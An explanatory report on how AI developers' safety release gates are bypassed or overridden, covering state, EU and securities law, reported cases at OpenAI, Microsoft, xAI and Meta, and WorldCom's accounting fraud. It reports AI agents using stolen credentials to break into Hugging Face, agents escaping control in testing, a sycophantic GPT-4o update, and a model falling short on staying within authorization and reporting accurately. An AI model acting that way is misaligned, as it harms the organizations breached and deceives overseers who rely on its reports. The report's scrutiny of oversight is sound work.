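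California and OpenAI already disagree about how much the company has disclosed. In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and told Myrow it had briefed the attorney general's office several times. An OpenAI spokesperson said in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

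The "80 incidents" that Attorney General Bonta cited are OpenAI's own count of the times it lost control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed attacks. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report only those that met the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to widen the law. The company wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information.

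### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, a month too late to apply to Heron's launch. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. A briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as largely tracking the other two. All three require developers to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents. Comparisons by three other law firms set out the main differences: Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and a July briefing by DLA Piper (2026).

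| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protections in the statute | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |

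The audit could expose an unreported override if the auditor compared the date of the reviewers' finding with the date of Heron's release. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, explains that a large developer must hire a third party each year to check its compliance with the law's framework requirements. The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer would have 30 days after receiving the audit to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, lists a developer's failure to follow its own framework among the violations that carry a fine.

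However, if the chief executive overrode the gate just after one annual audit, the next might not examine the decision for a year, by which time Heron's weights could be public. The auditor also measures compliance against the company's own framework, so if that framework allowed the chief executive to reject the reviewers' advice, the auditor might find nothing wrong.

### Whether federal law will displace the state laws

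Congress could override all three state laws but had not done so by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the main attempts over the previous year were an executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. The order, signed in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Under the Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement, a federal regulatory scheme pre-empts a state law such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy organization, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to pre-empt state law.

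The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, poses a more direct threat because Congress clearly has that power. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, published an outline that would let more protective state laws stand. She had not yet released the full text.

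The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but it remains unclear what the new Congress will do about AI. Illinois has prepared for a federal law in SB 315. State officials must designate federal requirements at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer that meets them can satisfy the corresponding parts of SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

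### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, or risks of large-scale harm to the public. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, a developer that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter must base each decision to develop, release or use a model on whether the systemic risks are acceptable.

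If Heron were a signatory and its chief executive launched the model despite agreeing that the risk was unacceptable, the company would be breaking that commitment. An executive who judged the risk acceptable, against the reviewers' advice, would have to defend that judgment to a regulator. The company must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model that includes its reasons for proceeding. Under METR's template, which draws mainly on the Code, the developer produces this report before release. The company must also keep records of important risk decisions, including the reasons, for at least ten years and show them to the AI Office on request. European regulators could therefore find the reviewers' objection without waiting for an accident or a whistleblower.

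The Code also requires companies to divide responsibility for risk. A board committee or an independent body must oversee the company's risk management, at least one member of management must support and monitor it, and someone such as the head of internal audit must assure the board that the process is adequate. The chief executive could still make the final decision, but several people would have a duty to examine that decision.

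Because the Code is voluntary, any fine comes under the Act itself. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the fine could reach $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation and more than half of what the two-month delay would have cost Heron's developer.

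### The White House accord and duties to investors

The White House accord of September 2026 calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at AI companies. It is voluntary, so the government could not fine Heron's developer for ignoring it. An auditor or committee with access to the reviewers' finding might still alert directors to the override if they would otherwise have missed it. If the company falsely claimed to have these controls, it could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about its management of catastrophic risk.

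A company that listed its shares on a stock market would also owe legal duties to investors. Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it must file a registration statement describing its business and the risks. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy those shares can sue if the statement contained a material falsehood or omission, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud, also covers what the company says later, but investors must show intent or recklessness.

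Suppose the registration statement said that the company never releases a model against its reviewers' advice, when the chief executive had already done so with Heron. Investors who lost money could argue that the claim misled them. A warning that safeguards "may" fail can mislead in the same way if they have already failed. If the override came after the filing, the claim would have been true when made, and investors would need to find a later false statement. Their losses could far exceed the state penalties, but any compensation would go to shareholders, not to people Heron had harmed. If the company were listed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would also protect employees who reported suspected securities fraud, whatever their job.

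### The incentive to write vague frameworks

Courts often treat a general claim such as "we take safety seriously" as too vague to mislead investors. Laws that enforce published frameworks may also reward vagueness. If a state can fine a company for breaking a specific rule but not for writing a vague one, the company's lawyers have a reason to recommend vague rules. The Future of Life Institute points to a passage in xAI's 2025 framework under which the benefits of deployment "may outweigh the risks" that a particular benchmark identifies. A company with that wording in its framework could release Heron after a bad test result and plausibly claim to have complied.

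OpenAI uses two documents, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework, and describes the first as including internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. If OpenAI departed only from the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that SB 53 did not apply. California could answer that the Frontier Governance Framework relies on Appendix B for deployment decisions.

Few companies would rewrite their safety policy to avoid a $1 million fine, so the incentive to do so in California is weaker than it first appears. But a fine that small also gives them little reason to obey the policy.

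A law can better answer the objection by setting minimum requirements for the framework. SB 53 lists ten subjects that every framework must address, including danger thresholds and the review of safeguards before release. A company that omitted one would face the same maximum penalty as a company that broke its own rules. A company that loosened a rule would have to publish its justification. But SB 53 mostly prescribes topics, and a company can describe its approach to thresholds without adopting strict ones. The EU Code does more to prevent this, because signatories must keep their frameworks at least "state-of-the-art" and must judge whether the risk is acceptable before every release, even if their own documents promise less. American states could reduce the incentive further by requiring each framework to specify which findings block a release and who may set them aside.

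## Reported cases at AI developers

Outsiders know little about how often anyone at an AI developer has overridden a safety gate. The few reported cases are mostly from OpenAI, and the evidence for them varies in quality. A company's admission is strong evidence that a lapse occurred, since no company gains by inventing one, but weaker evidence of why it happened. Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, but witnesses also forget, and some hold grudges. A plaintiff's court filing presents one side of the case, even where it quotes genuine documents. When a newspaper relies on unnamed employees, readers have to trust the reporter's judgment of those sources.

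### Microsoft's test in India

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. Late that year Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported the test in June 2024, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that spring. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used the model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

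This was a bypass, because nobody submitted the model for safety review. The evidence is unusually good, since Microsoft had to withdraw a denial. But it is not clear from the reporting who approved the test or why. A manager may have wanted to avoid the board, or may have thought a small trial did not count as a release.

Kokotajlo said the safety board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. OpenAI's directors also found out late. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, who published a book about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2025, wrote that an employee told one director about the test in a hallway. The directors had just spent hours in a meeting where Altman did not mention it.

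The board could withhold its approval, but Microsoft already had the model and could run it anyway. Requiring a second party's approval is a much stronger safeguard if that party can also stop the model from being transferred, for example because it controls access to the weights.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023, a dispute arose over whether the same safety board had to review GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI was preparing. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had said the model did not need the board's review. Murati checked with the top lawyer, who denied saying so.

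Murati has since given a similar account under oath. Her recorded testimony came out in May 2026 at the trial of a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, which accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that Murati said Altman had incorrectly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. Dupré does not name the model, but the details match Hagey's account of GPT-4 Turbo.

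If Murati is right, this was an attempted bypass. If the lawyers had cleared the model, or Altman had misunderstood them, it was a disagreement about which releases the gate covered. Murati now runs a competing AI company, so she has some interest in the matter. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, so she was not simply hostile to him (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Her testimony is good evidence of what Altman told her and what she thought of it, but weaker evidence of what he believed at the time. It does not establish that OpenAI released a model without review.

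The episode also shows how easily someone could bypass a safety gate by claiming an exemption. Few employees would question a chief executive who said the lawyers had approved something. Murati did, and she was senior enough to get an answer. If exemptions counted only when the people entitled to grant them did so in writing, the gate would not depend on someone like her questioning the claim.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board." Helen Toner, a director who voted to remove him, later said that he had misled the board about OpenAI's safety processes "on multiple occasions," according to Fortune (2024). She also said that he had not told the board about the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. At the trial Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about that launch.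 Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but her account agrees with Toner's on this point. The launch would count as a bypass only if a rule required the board's approval, and neither woman is reported to have said that one did.

Safety reviews were only part of the board's complaint. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, which summarizes the reporting up to May 2024, gives more weight to a claim that Altman had led one director to believe, falsely, that another wanted Toner removed. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, reportedly compiled 20 examples of Altman misleading executives. He testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The dismissal should therefore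 not be treated as a case of a board enforcing a release gate.

Altman returned within days. About 95 percent of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and Microsoft intervened on his side. Murati, who was briefly interim chief executive, testified that the company had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart." Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after an investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal." Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information, which makes the finding less reassuring.

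*Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (Axios, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jury rejected the suit, which was about OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. The verdict did not settle whether Murati's testimony about the safety board was true, because jurors could have believed it and still found against Musk.

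In 2023, OpenAI's directors had clear legal authority over the chief executive, but they could not sustain their decision to dismiss him against opposition from the staff and the largest investor. Dismissal was also a drastic response to a dispute about candor. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can now halt a single release, a power that might be easier to use because the company could survive it. So far as is publicly known, the committee has never used this power against the chief executive's wishes.

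### Tests hurried to meet a launch date

A company can also weaken a gate by giving testers too little time. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush tests of GPT-4o so that it could launch in May as planned. They ran the tests for catastrophic risks in a single week. One unnamed employee said that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the newspaper that the team had completed them but that the company was rethinking its approach.

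The release of GPT-4o was not an override, because no one in this account says the model failed. In August 2024 OpenAI published a risk rating of "medium" for the model, and its framework at the time, which was a weak gate, allowed release at that level. The evidence of time pressure is fairly good, because employees described it and OpenAI partly conceded it. It is unknown whether another month would have changed the result.

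A lawsuit has since claimed that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's testing. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) reports on the suit, brought by a Canadian mother who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her 24-year-old daughter's suicidal thoughts before her death. The allegations are so far unproven. The hurried week of testing included tests for dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, which would probably not have revealed how the model treated a user in distress. The family's lawyers would therefore need to show that OpenAI skimped on a different kind of test, or never had one.

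A similar complaint arose months before a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter to Altman by 20 House Democrats, who cite the New York Times, reported in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The lawmakers add that OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter on August 31.

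Readers of the letter get the accusation third-hand. It describes a refusal to strengthen a safeguard rather than a breach of a rule, so this case is also best described as a weak gate. If the account is accurate, the refusal had serious consequences. OpenAI has said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. But the company improved those monitors after it knew what the agents had done, and the ones available in the spring might have caught less.

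### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. Users noticed quickly, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's May 2025 post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explains in unusual detail how the company decided to launch the update.

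Before an update of this kind, OpenAI ran automated tests, had expert testers talk to the model, checked it for serious dangers and tried it on a small share of users. The automated results looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts, however, said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone, and nobody had flagged sycophancy as such. OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company went with the automated and user trial results despite the experts' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

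OpenAI overruled some of its expert testers, but the update had passed every check with a defined standard. The testers could give their impressions as advice but could not fail a model. The case is therefore an example of a weak gate, with an element of override. The evidence that OpenAI overruled the testers is strong because the company volunteered an account that embarrassed it, though its post does not name the people who made the decision.

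User approval was a poor guide here because people tend to like flattery. OpenAI had also relied on it in training, by adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company concluded that this addition had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. When it then took trial users' approval as evidence that the update was good, it was partly measuring how much they liked the sycophancy.

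OpenAI promised to treat behavioral problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also planned to test for sycophancy and to let volunteers try some updates early. The first promise would turn the testers' advice into a gate, but we cannot estimate from the company's account how many harmless updates that gate would block. Testers may have had similar misgivings about many earlier updates that turned out to be harmless, and a developer that stopped every time would release very little.

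### Grok's altered instructions

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The change directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. According to xAI, it violated company policy and bypassed the code review, in which a colleague has to approve a change before it takes effect.

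xAI's admission makes it fairly certain that this was a bypass. The explanation is less certain because xAI did not name the person or describe their position. The public therefore cannot tell whether a junior employee escaped review, which would reveal a technical flaw in the controls, or a senior employee did so or ordered it, which would raise the problem that auditors call management override.

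The May incident was the second of its kind in three months. In February 2025, users found that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made that change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

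In both cases, a few sentences of instructions changed how an existing model behaved toward millions of people. A gate that covers only new models would miss such changes. Publishing the prompts is a sensible remedy because outsiders can then spot a change even if internal review fails, as long as the published prompts are the ones in use.

### Meta's chatbots and minors

In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal Meta messages that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in a lawsuit over the safety of children on the company's platforms. According to the filing, members of Meta's safety staff objected in early 2024 to companion chatbots that could hold romantic or sexual conversations and that minors would be able to use. One employee wrote that the team had pushed for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the AI group had refused, citing a decision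 by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

Meta answered that the state had selected documents to create a misleading picture. It said the records showed Zuckerberg directing that sexually explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an executive can prohibit explicit conversations for younger teenagers and still reject the stricter limits that the safety staff proposed.

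According to the state, this was an override of staff advice, but it is not clear that the chatbots had failed a formal gate. The messages appear genuine, and employees wrote them at the time, which makes them better evidence than recollections years later. But the most damaging message is a subordinate's report of what other managers said Zuckerberg had decided, and the attorney general chose which messages to quote.

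Other evidence suggests that Meta's written standards were themselves lax. In August 2025 Reuters obtained an internal document of rules for the company's chatbots, approved by legal, policy and engineering staff, that permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A reviewer who applied those rules would have passed a chatbot that flirted with a child, so nobody needed to override the safety gate to release one. In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

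### A gate that held

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorized and for reporting accurately on its work. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain describing a trade-off in which a model that takes care not to exceed its instructions may give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up than earlier models.

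OpenAI gave up the model's persistence, at least for a time, because its own tests had found a defect. Customers would have valued that persistence, so the decision is a better test of a gate than one about a model with no appeal. The evidence is a company statement that followed a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI had not published the required score or the model's result, so outsiders cannot check how far the model fell short.

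Jain's statement also leaves out who decided. If the safety staff recommended against release and Altman agreed, the case doesn't show what would happen if he disagreed. The timing also favored caution. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had accessed publicly available information on the websites of two government agencies, and several AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. A failed launch that week would have been especially damaging. The safety gate was not overridden, but there was less pressure to release than a company might face in a quieter month with a competitor ahead.

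OpenAI's monitoring rule also makes stopping the default in training and testing. Help Net Security reports that when a monitor raises an alarm about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If people disagree or nobody is sure, the work stops, so a junior employee doesn't have to persuade a senior one before acting. OpenAI has not reported how often staff pause work under the rule, or who may restart it.

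### The dispute over the preparedness team

The reported breakup of OpenAI's preparedness team matters because the people who run the tests and assess the results can lose influence without anyone overruling them. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes two accounts of the change. According to the Financial Times, senior staff in existing teams took over the work. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded the team and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself all reported to Jain. Both accounts have different people leading the work on different dangers, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team.

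There is a reasonable case for having specialists work beside the engineers instead of in a central team. They learn of problems early, whereas a central team can end up filing warnings without acting on them. But a specialist who reports a danger may delay the work of close colleagues, and no single group may notice that several moderate risks add up. Outsiders would have less reason to worry if OpenAI disclosed who now decides that a model has crossed a threshold.

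OpenAI moved the first head of its preparedness team, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by April 2025. That month, a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that all governance had moved to the Safety Advisory Group (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead preparedness and moved to a narrower role about five months later. None of these changes amounts to an override, and reorganizations are common at a company growing as fast as OpenAI. But someone who holds such a post for a few months has little time to build the standing needed to oppose a launch.

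The Next Web points out that OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, after the reported breakup. The company could therefore still stop work after the reorganization.

### The three dismissed employees

At the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR when, at OpenAI's invitation, it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

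The dismissals followed a leak to the news site The Information, which reported on September 1 that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of the model's reasoning. OpenAI began an inquiry, and its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who had criticized Anthropic's security revision and later helped METR analyze the break-in. They asked to see the three employees' messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and found that some were set to disappear. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the company called the three into simultaneous meetings a week later and fired them. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

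OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on sensitive information. Its research leaders said in a public note that the inquiry had found a breach of trust "beyond what’s outlined in the letter they published" and that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, without linking the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face break-in (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

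The employees give a different account. Korbak said the company told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which was his job, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said the stated reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She said that she had been given access to it for recruiting, that she had asked the company to remove that access, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

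In an open letter of October 8, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni appealed to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. They wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

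The available evidence does not settle the dispute. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and a company can discipline someone for using an unapproved channel without objecting to what they said. Its spokeswoman said that Signal was not approved, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and OpenAI prefers to keep personnel matters private. The disappearing messages might have shown whether the accusation was true. In their letter, the House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by November 13 what the three had shared and with whom.

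The three employees suspected that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. That has not happened so far, and METR is among the four organizations to which the company has since promised access. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, employees who believe that contact with an outside investigator could get them fired will be more careful about it. The public and the directors who oversee the chief executive would then hear of fewer overrides.

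### Why the cases give no rate

The public cannot calculate what share of gate decisions end in an override, because it has neither the number of overrides nor the total number of decisions. The table shows how the main cases came to light.

| Case | Classification | How it became public | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Bypass | A former employee told a newspaper, and Microsoft then admitted it | A year and a half |
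| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Attempted bypass, disputed | A journalist's reporting, then sworn testimony | A year and a half |
| GPT-4o testing, 2024 | Weak gate | Employees told a newspaper | Two months |
| Meta's chatbots, 2024 | Override, alleged | Documents in a state lawsuit | Two years |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Weak gate | Users noticed, and OpenAI explained | Days |
| Grok's instructions, May 2025 | Bypass | Users noticed, and xAI explained | Days |
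| Monitoring of OpenAI's tests, 2026 | Weak gate, alleged | A newspaper report and a congressional letter | Months |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Gate that held | A newspaper report, then a company statement | Unknown |

Users exposed the problem within days when the effects appeared in a chatbot's answers, but decisions that left no visible trace took months or years to emerge, some only through a lawsuit. Others have probably never been leaked or challenged in court. An override that did no harm is especially likely to stay hidden, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often executives who overrule a gate turn out to be wrong. Successful uses of gates are underreported too, since a company has little reason to announce that it delayed a product nobody had heard of.

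Comparisons between companies are no more reliable. One developer might override its gate in 2 of 100 decisions, with half of those overrides becoming public. Another might override its gate in 20 of 100 decisions, with only one in 20 of those overrides becoming public. Each would have one known case on average, although the second overrides its gate ten times as often. OpenAI appears most often in the table partly because its former directors and employees have spoken openly and because a rich competitor sued it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear in the table, which could mean that they respect their gates or that their employees disclose less.

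Calculating a rate would require a log of every gate decision, including the uneventful ones, with the reviewers' finding and its date. Developers may well keep such records, but no outsider has published a count from them.

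## Fraud records on senior staff who override controls

Investigators know much more about overrides of accounting controls, because regulators and courts can demand ledgers, emails and testimony. The record of a large accounting fraud therefore often shows who gave an order, who objected, and how the order went through anyway.

### How WorldCom's executives got past its controls

WorldCom, a US telephone company, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002. Its board asked three directors who had just joined to find out what had happened. Their *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) identified more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries made between 1999 and 2002.

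The largest group of entries concerned line costs, the cost of carrying calls and data. Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive, had promised investors double-digit growth. The company told them that line costs were steady at about 42 percent of revenue, but the true figure was typically above 50 percent. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, directed the entries that hid the difference. In 1999 and 2000 his staff reduced reported line costs by drawing on about $3.3 billion in reserves that the company had set aside for other bills or still needed. When those reserves ran low, Sullivan had $3.5 billion of line costs recorded as assets.

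WorldCom could report profits in quarters when it had lost money because it treated the cost of carrying calls like the cost of buying cable. A company may spread the cost of a cable over the years it expects to use it, but it has to deduct the cost of carrying a quarter's calls from that quarter's profit. In the second quarter of 2001, WorldCom turned a pre-tax loss of $401 million into a profit of $159 million by moving $560 million in this way.

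The orders needed very little paperwork. In April 2001 a director in the General Accounting group gave a manager one page of amounts and account numbers, which she used to enter a $771 million reduction in line costs. She had no concerns because she often entered sums of $500 million to $1 billion on similar instructions. Two quarters later David Myers, the controller, passed along the next figure on a Post-it Note.

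WorldCom had controls that should have stopped this. One group approved capital spending, another kept the records of the company's assets, and a written policy set out which costs could count as assets. But the false entries began in General Accounting, after the quarter had ended, and did not go through the usual approval process. The two groups learned of each figure when it was already in the ledger or about to be, and then had to make their own reports agree with it.

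By the end of 2001 some employees were refusing to take part. A manager in the group that approved capital spending would not divide the latest sum among the company's lines of business, so his superior did it. The staff who kept the asset records did not want to make the entry, and Betty Vinson in General Accounting made it. The next quarter, the director who had supplied the one-page sheet would not ask his staff to make the entry, and the head of asset records also refused. Two weeks later Vinson entered $818 million. Refusing took courage, because people feared for their jobs, but it only delayed the fraud, since the executives needed just one willing person with access to the ledger. Vinson later pleaded guilty and received a five-month prison sentence.

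The people responsible for checking WorldCom's accounts could not see enough of them. Internal audit reported mostly to Sullivan, and until 2002 it generally examined operations rather than financial reporting. When Myers learned in July 2001 that the department was reviewing line costs, he told the employee who managed the accounting system's security to keep the auditors away from the senior executives' adjustments. The outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, relied on WorldCom's controls without testing them properly. WorldCom repeatedly denied Andersen access to the computerized ledger, and Andersen did not tell the board's audit committee, which was responsible for overseeing the accounts, about its trouble getting information. The committee met for as little as three to five hours a year. Directors who compared line costs with the budget might have noticed something odd, but in September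 2001 the budget staff, following instructions, retroactively cut the year's line-cost budget by $2.7 billion.

Ebbers resigned in April 2002. Soon afterward the internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, began reviewing capital spending and continued even though Sullivan and Myers discouraged them. They found the transfers in the ledger that Andersen had not been allowed to see, and Myers eventually admitted that he could not justify them. The audit committee acted quickly once it heard of the problem, giving Sullivan a chance to defend the accounting. The company's new outside auditors rejected his defense, and the board dismissed him. WorldCom announced the false entries on June 25, about 14 months after it first recorded line costs as assets.

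Beresford and colleagues could not interview Ebbers, Sullivan or Myers, and they had no direct evidence that Ebbers knew about this device. But they held him responsible for the culture and much of the pressure behind the fraud. A federal jury convicted Ebbers in 2005, after Sullivan pleaded guilty and testified against him.

### What the auditing profession advises

*Management override of internal controls* (2005), guidance for audit committees from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), recommends six actions. WorldCom's directors had fallen short on all of them. IEUA, a California water agency, gave its own directors the 2016 edition in its *Audit Committee Package* (2017).

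| Action | What the audit committee should do | What happened at WorldCom |
|---|---|---|
| Stay skeptical | Set aside beliefs about managers' honesty and ask awkward questions | Directors were reluctant to challenge Ebbers even when they disagreed with him |
| Understand the business | Learn what drives earnings and how managers' pay might tempt them to distort results | Committee members did not understand the company's internal finances well enough |
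| Discuss how fraud could happen | Hold at least part of the discussion without managers in the room | Ebbers controlled the board's agenda and discussions |
| Use the code of conduct to judge the culture | Compare managers' behavior with the code and read staff surveys | Ebbers reportedly called the effort to write a code a "colossal waste of time" |
| Support whistleblowers | Receive every complaint about senior managers directly, with no one filtering them | The written policy sent complaints to managers, human resources or the legal department |
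| Build a wide network of informants | Meet internal and outside auditors, the directors who set pay, and key employees | Outside directors had almost no contact with staff except at presentations |

The AICPA argues for skepticism because most overrides are committed by "good executives gone bad" rather than by people who were always dishonest. A director who trusts the chief executive because they have known each other for years is therefore relying on the wrong evidence. *Guidance issued on management override of internal controls*, a notice about the original edition, adds that when managers use fictitious entries, the chief financial officer and the controller (the posts Sullivan and Myers held) generally devise them.

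The guidance represents the views of a task force and has no official authority. The task force offers no data showing that companies that follow the guidance suffer fewer frauds, and it concedes that override is very difficult to detect. Some of the advice has since become a professional norm. The Institute of Internal Auditors' 2017 standards, which the same package reprints, call for the head of internal audit to report to the board on the substance of the work, and give as examples the board approving that person's appointment, removal and pay. If WorldCom had followed this model, Sullivan would not have been the main superior of the people investigating him.

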